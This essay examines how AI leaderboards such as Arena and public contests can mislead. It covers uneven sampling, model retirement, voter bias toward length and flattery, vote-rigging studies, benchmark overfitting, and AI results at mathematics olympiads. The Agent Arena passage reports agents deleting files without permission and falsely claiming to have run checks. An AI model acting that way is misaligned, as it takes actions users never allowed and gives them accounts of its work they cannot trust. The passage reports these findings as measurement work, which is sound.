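Suppose Arena collects 10,000 votes a day. A model with a 34% sampling rate gets 3,400 votes, so after one day its score has a margin of error of about 12 points. A model with a 3.3% rate gets 330 votes and a margin of about 37 points. The second model needs about three days to reach the 1,000 votes Arena requires for a rating, while the first needs about seven hours.

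Extra votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's score but don't raise the score on average. This helps a model that deserves its rank and hurts one that would need luck to reach it. The more certain benefits to the developer are a faster result and more prompts.

In its 2025 reply to the audit, Arena said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It added that the biggest companies often had several of the best models. User experience is a reasonable concern for a platform whose voters are volunteers who come for free answers. The April 2026 rules openly allowed extra battles for new and leading models. The October rules describe sampling as "typically uniform", with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", but no longer specify which models benefit.

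Both versions also require every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. Unreleased models could therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and write up to 40% of the answers. The rules don't show how close Arena comes to these limits.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to use a method that its own founders proposed in 2024. It would choose each pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about them:

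√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1)).

Here *n* is the number of votes the pair already has, and V measures how much individual votes vary. A pair with 10 votes would come up about 30 times as often as a pair with 100 votes and the same V. The auditors saw no evidence that Arena was using this method. Using it would spread votes more evenly, but visitors would see more answers from weak models.

Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of that kind occur, to keep uneven sampling from biasing the scores. Suppose a model wins 60% of 900 battles against one opponent and 40% of 100 battles against a stronger one. Its plain win rate is 58%, but it falls to 50% if both opponents count equally. The 100 battles then count for half the result, so the typical random error rises from about 1.5 percentage points to 2.6. Arena applies the same idea in its Bradley-Terry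 calculation, and acknowledged when it introduced the change that the confidence intervals had widened.

If the Bradley-Terry model described votes perfectly, uneven pairings wouldn't bias the scores even without weights. The weights help because a model may do unusually well against a particular opponent. They don't change how many prompts each developer receives.

### Retired models

Singh and colleagues examined the 243 public models on Arena in spring 2025 and found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles. Arena's official list of retired models had only 47 names, so Arena had almost stopped showing at least 158 models without listing them as retired.

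The platform dropped about 80% of proprietary models, whose developers keep the model files private, and 88% to 89% of open ones. This left about one in five proprietary models in regular use, compared with about one in eight or nine open models.

Arena's policy at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three developers offered a better model at the same or a lower price. The auditors objected that nobody outside Arena could check whether a model met these conditions, because the policy didn't make clear whether one was enough and the price of an open-weight model depends on who hosts it. They proposed retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source), so that no group would lose a larger share than another.

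Arena didn't adopt that proposal, but it promised to mark retired models. According to its October 2026 rules, a public list records every model it has retired from battles, and the changelog links to updates on the code-sharing site GitHub. The rules still give only examples of grounds for retirement, and they no longer mention a minimum number of votes. The list makes removals visible, but it might not include models that Arena shows very rarely and hasn't formally retired.

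### How retirement can distort the scores

Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when a model retires just as the mix of prompts changes. They used four models, A to D, that had different strengths on two tasks. Task 1 dominated the first 1,000 battles, and the next 1,000 shifted towards Task 2. They ran the simulation once with all four models competing throughout, and once with D retired at the halfway point. When D retired, A and D ranked lower than in the full competition, and B and C ranked higher.

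For example, B had a 90% chance of beating D on Task 1 but only a 20% chance on Task 2. If they met only on Task 1, B would lead by about 382 points. If visitors then asked only for Task 2, D should lead by about 241 points, but if D had been retired, there would be no new matches to correct its rating. The error can spread to A and C, because the Bradley-Terry calculation uses B's record against D to rate B's other opponents.

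The researchers chose extreme win rates, and with only four models, each one has a large influence on the rest. Real demand changes less sharply, but the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English still rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. A model that was good at Russian and retired early would now have a score that understated its value. Arena's own decisions can also change the mix of prompts. In May 2026 it began to count votes from battles that it had inserted into ordinary chats with a single model, where the prompts were longer, harder and more often about coding. Reweighting by the number of battles doesn't correct for a change in what people ask.

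Retiring models can also break the chain of comparisons that the Bradley-Terry model needs. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave seven models known strengths and ran 2,000 battles. When any two models could be paired, the calculation recovered the correct order. When the pairings were restricted, it ranked four of the seven incorrectly.

The audit doesn't show that Arena's comparisons ever became disconnected. Disconnection seems unlikely as long as each new model is compared with some older ones before Arena retires them, because Arena keeps the battles of retired models in its calculations. But comparing two models through a long chain of other models is less precise than comparing them directly. If a chain has four links, each with an independent error of about 10 points, the total error will typically be about 20 points.

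Real votes also provide some evidence that the choice of models matters. Fleisig and colleagues found that removing one developer's models from the ranking could move other models by one to four places. Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had about 14,000 battles, while no other model had more than about 10,000. For 38% of models, adding or dropping a single competitor raised their rank more than dropping the same number of random battles did. Retiring models on Arena should have a milder effect, since their old battles still count.

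### Who gets the prompts

A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena's visitors send to the model. A developer whose model runs on an outside host doesn't automatically see these prompts. In early 2025, such a developer could use the data that Arena published or request 20% of the data from its models' battles, including the votes. Arena also shares conversation data with developers that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

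Singh and colleagues used the share of battles fought by each developer's models between January 2024 and March 2025 to estimate that developer's share of the data. By this estimate, Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, together slightly more than all 124 open models combined. The last column of the table divides each group's share by its number of models.

| Type of model | Number of models | Share of data | Average share per model |
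|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source, with more permissive licences | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model. The gap between companies is much larger and also depends on how many models each company enters. When the researchers went from one variant of their own models to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

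In its reply, Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The audit's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's count.

These shares measure how much data a developer could have collected. The auditors think companies probably used the data to improve their models, because a high rank is so valuable, but they have no direct evidence of this. Prompts are less informative than votes, because they show what people ask but not which answers they prefer.

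Old prompts help to predict new ones. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere, an average of 20% each month were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. If memorising answers to these let a model win 60% of its battles on them instead of 50%, its score would rise by only about 5 points. Since July 2025, Arena has also discarded most copies of the most common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. A developer probably gains more from learning what kinds of question to expect than from memorising answers.

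### Training on Arena data

The audit's main evidence that Arena data is valuable is the training experiment, in which a training mix with 70% Arena data raised a small model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues started each version from the same seven-billion-parameter model and trained it for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples in total. The examples that weren't from Arena came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

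The researchers describe the result as a 112% gain, which is relative to the starting win rate. It would be a rise of about 204 points on Arena's scale against the same opponent. Arena objected that the experiment used fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is not a reason to expect the same rise on Arena itself. Training on Arena data may have taught the model a style that this judge liked more than people would.

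Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. This is a good reason to use ArenaHard to compare ordinary models, but a weaker reason to trust it here, because a model trained on similar prompts may improve on ArenaHard without improving as much with human voters.

The researchers also consider their estimate conservative, because they didn't search for the best training settings and large companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But the first 30% of Arena data added 19 percentage points to the win rate, while the next 40% added only 7. A company that already has millions of conversations from its own chatbot might gain little from Arena's. A better test would be to enter the versions on Arena under code names and let visitors vote.

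### Tuning for a benchmark as a contest

Developers can also prepare for benchmarks with fixed questions. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this as a game between a benchmark's designer and several developers. Each model has an underlying quality that the designer can't see. The designer sets the procedure, and then each developer decides how much to spend on training for that kind of test. Such training doesn't require access to the test questions, and benchmark rules often don't forbid it. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the extra training.

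The researchers prove that under current benchmarks this game generally has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Suppose developer A's model has a true score of 50 and developer B's has a true score of 48, first place is worth $10 million, and each extra point costs $1 million. If neither has tuned its model, B can take first place by spending just over $2 million. A can then retake it by spending a little, and the spending escalates until B gives up. A then no longer needs to spend anything, but if it stops, B can overtake it again.

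The contest never settles because a tiny lead wins the whole prize. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French language models, includes a simpler game in which the reward grows smoothly with a developer's advantage over the others. Developers choose how much of the benchmark's data to train on. Suppose that training on all of it gives an advantage worth 10 over developers that don't, and has drawbacks worth 7, including the expected penalty for being caught. Each developer is then 3 better off by doing it, whatever the others do. If they all do it, the advantages cancel and each developer loses 7. The game settles on this result, which leaves every developer worse off than if none had trained on the data. Raising the expected penalty by more than 3 would remove the incentive to cheat.

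*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the tests in a multi-test benchmark as voters and the models as candidates, and calculates how many tests a developer must train for to put its model first. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the smallest set of tests to target. This difficulty offers limited protection against exploitation, because a developer only needs a set small enough to train for.

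Chen and colleagues favour a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the designer trains every model on the same small set of relevant examples before scoring it. Further training then brings much smaller gains. In the two-developer example, if each extra point now cost $6 million, overtaking the leader would cost more than the $10 million prize. Neither developer would tune its model, so the better model would rank first. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, this is the only equilibrium. In a case study of one benchmark, after 3,000 steps of training by the designer, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

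The proof assumes that a single number captures a model's quality on the benchmark and that developers know the quality of one another's models. In practice, the designer must also be able to train every model, and developers that keep their files private may not allow this. The test would also measure how well a model could perform with preparation, which may differ from how well the released product works. Arena has no fixed task to train for, so the nearest equivalent would be to give every developer the same data.

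Competition for rank can also lead developers to make real improvements. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) present a model in which developers divide their spending among skills such as mathematics and coding to win as many comparisons as possible. If a developer raises its win rate in one category by 10 percentage points, its overall win rate rises by 3 points when that category has 30% of the weight, but by only 0.3 points when it has 3%. If the weights follow the mix of prompts, the people who visit a leaderboard influence what developers work on.

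In this model, developers with similar methods can end up with similar products, while one with a lasting advantage in some skill may specialise in it. Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, but kept their particular strengths. The leading models became closer in performance, while usage spread across more developers. Companies responding only to their customers might behave similarly, so the data can't show how much leaderboards contributed.

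## What voters reward and how votes can be manipulated

The tastes of Arena's visitors influence what developers work on. Visitors usually vote just after reading the answers, and they don't have to check any facts or give a reason. This first impression may be all there is to measure for a birthday poem, but a confident, well-laid-out answer to a tax question can win even if it is wrong.

### Length, formatting and tone

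In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry calculation. They measured each answer's length and counted its headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature they took the relative difference between the two answers,

z = (a − b) / (a + b),

where *a* and *b* are, for example, the lengths of the answers from models A and B. An answer of 520 words against one of 500 gives a difference of only 0.02, while 40 words against 20 gives 0.33. The calculation then estimates a weight γ for the feature along with the models' strengths:

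P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B + γz))).

Each additional feature adds its own γz term. The corrected score uses only the strength R, so it estimates how a model would do against opponents that wrote in the same style.

If the weight for length is 0.3 and a model always writes twice as much as its opponents, z is 1/3 and length alone adds 0.1 to the model's apparent strength, or about 17 points. That would move the model up about eight places near the top of Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

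On the 2024 leaderboard, correcting for length and formatting moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and the calculation treats that the same as padding. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomised trials. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to showing uncorrected scores by default on its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

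LMArena's later post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. A language model sorted answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Arena found that very positive answers, which were enthusiastic and highly encouraging, beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead would win. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. After Arena corrected for emojis and tone, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

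These results suggest that flattery could win votes, but the categories didn't separate flattery from deserved encouragement. Better models may also write more warmly, in which case tone explains only part of the 64%.

### Mistakes that voters miss

Correcting for style doesn't show whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena began checking facts in a random sample of battles. Software splits each answer into separate claims, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a separate comparison on factual accuracy, regardless of which answer the voter chose.

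Arena checked more than two million claims. In the text battles, 87% of claims were true, and the average answer contained about five. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate. When Arena gave factual accuracy more weight, OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or held steady, Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. The combined ranking, which readers have to switch on, gives accuracy a weight of 25%. An answer that makes no claims can't lose on factual accuracy, so Arena still needs votes to penalise models that avoid errors by being unhelpful.

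### Scoring agents by what they do

Users increasingly give AI agents whole tasks, such as building a website or editing a set of files. A person who sees the finished work may not know what the agent did to produce it. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which scores models partly on how users behave in their sessions, such as whether they download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt.

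Arena's Alignment Index followed on 8 October. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists the three kinds of failure it tracks as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best. Newer generations did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. Someone voting on the finished product could easily miss both failures.

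Session measures still depend on the platform's choices. Agent Arena's original steerability score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. Arena changed the formula in September 2026. Two weeks later, it replaced its measure of errors in command-line work with one judged by a language model, and many models changed rank.

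AI judges are also biased. Arena reported in September that language models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Manipulating a session score would probably take more effort than casting a vote, because someone would have to act out a whole task. But a platform can move many models up or down at once by changing its formula.

### Votes cast to help a model

In early 2025, two research groups showed that outsiders might be able to move Arena's ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, by Min, Pang and colleagues, used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate attacks. According to Castle, a company that sells bot detection, a few hundred extra votes improved a model's rank in some simulations. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, found that about a thousand votes could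 manipulate a poorly protected copy of the leaderboard.

Fleisig and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. Bradley-Terry scores depend on how each model does against the whole field, so changing the results of other models can change which one ranks first. The Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it, has the same weakness.

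The researchers tested three ways to exploit this. In strategic voting, people vote to help a chosen model, including in battles where it doesn't appear. In strategic nomination, someone enters copies of models that the chosen model tends to beat but its rivals don't. In strategic prompting, people vote honestly but ask only questions that suit the chosen model.

| Method | Limit in the test | Largest rise |
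|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | 10,000 added votes | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | 10 added copies | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | 10,000 added votes | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both limits | 45 places |

These are the most extreme cases. Nomination usually moved a model one to seven places, and the combined method moved only nine models by more than ten places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or 2% of the total.

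The votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. On that basis, 2% of the nine million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would be 180,000. But Arena's smaller leaderboards have around 100,000 votes. On any leaderboard, a new model's score is easier to change because the model has few votes. Adding 200 wins would raise the score of a model that has won half of its 4,000 battles by about 17 points, but would add less than half a point for a model with 190,000 battles.

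To collect those wins, voters would have to encounter the model often enough and recognise it. If it appeared in 5% of battles, they would need about 4,000 battles to see it 200 times. The main results for strategic voting assume that voters can recognise the model. Fleisig and colleagues tested this separately and identified open-weight models with more than 80% precision, and closed ones about 40% to 50% of the time. They judged this good enough for a simple form of strategic voting. Strategic prompting doesn't require recognising the model. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try any of the methods on a live leaderboard.

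### Defences

After the 2025 studies, the Huang group worked with Arena on defences including logins, limits on how fast people can vote and detection of malicious users. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter that discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. The filter removes less than 4% of votes. Two months later Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

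Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices consistently help one model, and limiting how many battles a person can view without voting. These checks would work less well if manipulators divided the strategic votes among themselves or mixed them with honest ones.

They propose countering nomination by giving more weight to wins by strong models. The idea comes from a variant of the Borda count that Nauru uses in its elections, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. Strategic candidates seem to have had much less success there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary count. In the Arena data, the change cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to eight, but the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Arena's first-party rule should also make nomination harder.

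Strategic prompting is harder to stop because every vote can be sincere. A platform could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, so that extra questions in one language would not give that language more weight. But rare kinds of question would then have more influence than users' needs justify, and results for the smallest groups would be the noisiest. The platform would also have to guess which groupings matter. When the researchers grouped prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, models still rose by up to 14 places.

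### How few votes decide first place

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched existing datasets for the most influential votes. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three votes, deleting five, or adding nine carefully chosen ones was enough to change the top model.

A few votes will always decide which of two almost tied models comes first, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. First place also changed after 15 reversals among 109,892 professional basketball results. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be clear even after allowing for the confidence intervals, it took about 13 times as many changes on average. Changes chosen at random barely affected the ranking. MT-Bench, a smaller set of human comparisons, was more stable in proportion to its size and took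 46 reversals among 3,355 votes.

A member of the public can't reverse or delete other people's votes, so the figure for added votes comes closest to describing a real attack. Arena, however, deletes votes whenever it filters its data. A filter that removes thousands of votes could easily change which of two nearly tied models comes first, even if Arena chose the filter for good reasons. When Arena overhauled its filters in January 2026, it reported minimal changes in rank, but larger changes in score where there were few votes.

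### Who would gain

A developer has the most obvious reason to want a higher rank, but it also has a reputation to lose. It can improve its chances within the rules by testing many variants in private. Employees and enthusiasts might vote for their favourite model without being asked. Traders on prediction markets could profit from a change in rank even if they have no connection to an AI company.

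A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, run monthly markets on who leads Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) sets out the rules for December 2026. Kalshi's contracts each name one model, and the exchange checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December. Polymarket's contracts name a company, and it checks at noon. Both use the ranking without the style correction, so a model could win these markets on length and formatting. For December 2025, Polymarket also ran a version with the correction on, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*

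DeFi Rate's monthly figures from August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million in trades on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and had fallen to about $4 million by October 2026. These totals count each trade, so they greatly overstate what anyone could win. Some of Polymarket's volume may also come from wash trading, in which traders in effect trade with themselves. Fortune (2025) reported on a Columbia University study of the practice there.

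Even a modest position could pay for some manipulation. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the terms of an older contract on the same leaderboard, set an "accountability level" of 25,000 contracts per member. At 20 cents each, that many would cost $5,000. If a trader could raise the chance of winning from 20% to 70%, the expected payout would be $17,500 and the expected profit $12,500, before the cost of the votes. The incentive is much weaker when one company is far ahead. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket put Google's chance of winning that month at about 97%, and for Google to lose, all three of its models at the top would have had to lose their lead.

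The fixed deadline makes manipulation easier, because false votes only need to stay in the count until the exchange checks the ranking. Under the older Kalshi terms, later corrections don't change the result. Castle describes a June 2026 case in which a song briefly reached first place on Spotify's US chart and Kalshi settled a market on it. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams, which dropped the song to fourth. Traders who had bet on it could have made about 20 times their stake, though nobody has shown that the people behind the streams had placed bets. Castle suggests that exchanges delay settlement while a platform investigates, and limit the size of a market to what manipulation would cost.

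### Evidence of actual manipulation

The studies show that manipulation could work under their assumptions, but they don't document a case in which a developer, supporter or trader rigged Arena's public ranking. Castle doesn't name one either. Arena described the votes it began filtering in September 2025 as arbitrary, which suggests careless voting more than organised manipulation.

An outsider would struggle to detect a careful campaign, especially one that used honest votes on selected prompts. Arena could more easily detect one because it can compare its users' voting histories. When Arena announced the filter for unusual voters, it didn't say how many votes the filter removed or which models those votes had favoured.

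## Public competitions

In a public competition, the organiser sets every entrant the same task, publishes the rules beforehand and announces a result on a fixed date. Entrants can't gain by flattering voters, because there are none, and in mathematics or programming the organiser can usually check whether an answer is right. But organisers also have expenses and financial backers, and they have to name a winner.

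### Why a contest needs a winner

Sponsors pay to share the attention that contests attract. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) holds a yearly final for the best university programming teams. The ICPC Foundation's president, Bill Poucher, named Huawei, JetBrains, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the sponsors of the 2025 final in Baku (SIA, *ICPC Foundation President highlights Azerbaijan's host role in World Finals*). OpenAI and Google also had AI systems attempt the problems. Sponsors meet possible recruits too. On the day of the final, the OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad said the company hoped some of the students would join it (Javadov, 2025, *OpenAI focuses on building bridges with Azerbaijani students*).

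A contest that ends in a tie for first place brings its sponsor little publicity. But when a contest has only a few problems, chance will usually produce a winner even if the leading systems are equally good. Suppose two systems each have an independent 70% chance of solving each of six problems. They will tie only about 25% of the time, and one will win the other 75%.

If the second system solves only 60% of such problems, it will score higher than the stronger system about 25% of the time and tie about 22% of the time. If the organiser breaks ties by speed and the two are equally fast, the weaker system finishes first in about 36% of contests. The organiser would need to set about 130 problems for the stronger system to score higher 95% of the time.

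### Submission limits and held-out test sets

Many contests let entrants submit repeatedly and see a score each time. An entrant can use those scores to learn the answers, even without looking at the questions. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant submits 100 lists of coin-flip answers. Each list will score about 50%, typically off by 0.8 percentage points. The entrant keeps the lists that scored above 50% and reverses every answer in the rest, so that all 100 are slightly better than chance. It then takes a majority vote of the lists on each question. The combined list will get about 55% of the answers right, and with 400 lists it would get about 60%. The entrant would still get 50% on any other questions.

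This is an extreme case of overfitting, which means adapting a system to the particular questions in a test. Entrants can also overfit accidentally by keeping whichever small changes happen to raise their score.

Two safeguards are a limit on how often an entrant may submit and a held-out test set. According to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), organisers usually divide their data into three parts. Entrants get the questions and answers in the first part to train on, but only the questions in the other two. Scores on the second part determine a public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the third determine the final ranking. Kaggle, the largest host of such contests, calls the final ranking the private leaderboard. This ranking serves roughly the same purpose in a contest as fresh votes do on Arena.

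A held-out set protects the prize but not the public leaderboard, which entrants, journalists and employers may follow for months. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* also warns that someone might inflate a public score to discourage rivals from making a final submission.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes keeping the public leaderboard accurate as well, by giving entrants a new score only when a submission clearly improves on their previous best.

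1. The organiser chooses a step size, for example one percentage point, and starts with no best score.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser measures its error rate on the public test set.
3. If the error is lower than the entrant's displayed best by more than one step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and displays it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the organiser displays the old best again.

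| Submission | Measured error | Error displayed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20.3% | 20% |
| Second | 19.6% | 20% |
| Third | 18.7% | 19% |
| Fourth | 18.2% | 19% |
| Fifth | 17.4% | 17% |

The entrant never learns that its fourth submission did slightly better than its third, so it can't build on a difference that may be luck. The coin-flip attack fails for the same reason. Only one or two of the 100 random lists would change the displayed score, and the entrant wouldn't know which of the others to reverse.

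Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's largest error is at most of the order of

(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3),

where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test questions. Under Kaggle's method, the worst-case error grows with √*k*. If entrants made 10,000 submissions instead of 100, that error could become ten times as large, while the Ladder's limit would rise by only about a quarter. The researchers also give a version that needs no step size and instead requires each improvement to be statistically significant.

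*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* reports that the Ladder can overfit badly when the test set is small. The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Many contests may also have little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent. When Blum and Hardt applied it to submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the leaderboard hardly changed, because little overfitting had occurred.

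### Kaggle's record and Baidu's 200 submissions

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They compared public leaderboard scores with the final, private scores, which came from data that each contest used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though both can vary a lot.

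Nearly 2,000 participants entered a contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated physics data. The team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth in the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically. The winner's place was secure, but a reanalysis found that the second and third entrants could have changed places by chance.

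The best-known breach of a submission limit happened at ImageNet, a contest in which programs recognise the objects in photographs. ImageNet's organisers (2015) announced in June that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. The limit was two submissions a week, or about 48 in that time. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked it not to submit again for 12 months. Baidu's team apologised for what it called a mistake.

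Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to AIwire (2015). The test set contained 100,000 images, so luck would typically move a score by about 0.07 percentage points. If all 200 submissions had been equally good and their errors independent, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. The real effect of luck was probably smaller, because similar programs get many of the same images wrong.

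By the same calculation, a team could have gained about 0.15 points from the permitted 48 submissions, so picking the luckiest of 200 instead of 48 added little. The calculation leaves out the organisers' second concern, that a team testing this often can also use the results to decide what to work on next.

The ImageNet episode is consistent with the Kaggle study. A Kaggle entrant that overfits the public leaderboard gains nothing in the final ranking and may lose places, but Baidu's team could publish the score from the test server itself, with no later test to correct it. The size of the lead also matters. A bias of a tenth of a point makes no difference when entrants are several points apart, but it can decide the ranking when two tenths separate Baidu from Google.

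### AI systems in human contests

Developers also announce results from contests designed for people. These contests are attractive tests because the problems are new and readers already know what a gold medal means. Test conditions have varied widely, and none of the developers in the cases below disclosed how much computing they used.

| Contest and AI entrant | Entry terms | Time allowed | Attempts | Who graded |
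|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad 2025, Google | Official AI entry | 4.5 hours a session | Number of drafts undisclosed | Olympiad coordinators |
| Mathematical Olympiad 2025, OpenAI | No official entry | 4.5 hours a session | Number of drafts undisclosed | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| Mathematical Olympiad 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu | Problems supplied after the students' exam | A set limit | Number of drafts undisclosed | Olympiad organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
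| ICPC 2025, Google | Remote entry, starting 10 minutes late | 5 hours | 17 submissions, 10 problems solved | ICPC |
| ICPC 2025, OpenAI | Separate test environment | 5 hours | 20 submissions, 12 problems solved | ICPC |
| AtCoder 2025, OpenAI | Exhibition match at an event it sponsored | 10 hours | One live contest | AtCoder |
| AtCoder 2026, OpenAI | The same, in two divisions | Two days and 7 hours | One live contest in each | AtCoder |

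The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that only Google had officially entered, but that OpenAI published first, on 19 July. Google followed two days later, so OpenAI got the first headlines without official marking. In posts that Willison collected, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had waited because the IMO's board wanted experts to verify the results and students to receive their acclaim first. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that a board member had asked OpenAI to wait only until the award ceremony was over, and that it had done so.

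The official marking was also less formal than the marking of students' work. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark answers on the spot. For students, several coordinators discuss each mark and use a confidential marking scheme. Another attendee's account, *IMO 2025* (2025), calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". However, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points in the company's own announcement. Both companies published their proofs, so other mathematicians could check them, and the scores are not seriously in doubt.

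It is much less clear how the systems reached those scores. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computing power used, any human involvement or the reproducibility of the results, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. Google's system explored several solutions in parallel before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, add that Google gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on IMO questions. Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that OpenAI used an experimental model with extra computing power while it worked on the problems.

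Suppose a system has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem each time it tries. If it writes 20 independent drafts, there is an 88% chance that at least one is correct. A system that can recognise the correct draft will solve the problem 88% of the time, while one that picks a draft at random will succeed only 10% of the time. Recognising a good proof is a real skill, though using it this way takes a lot of computation. If a person with the answers picked the draft, the result would be best-of-N selection and would greatly overstate what the system could do alone. No evidence suggests that either company did this, but a mark on the final answer can't rule it out.

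Entering a competition officially can keep a developer from hiding a bad result, but only if the organiser registers AI entrants in advance and publishes every score.

A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, each reported 42 out of 42. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, entrants had to submit within a time limit, and Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, then gave the problems to four other AI models and reported that they all scored 42 too. This was one investor's private test, but if the scores are right, the IMO can no longer show which of these systems is best.

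### The programming finals

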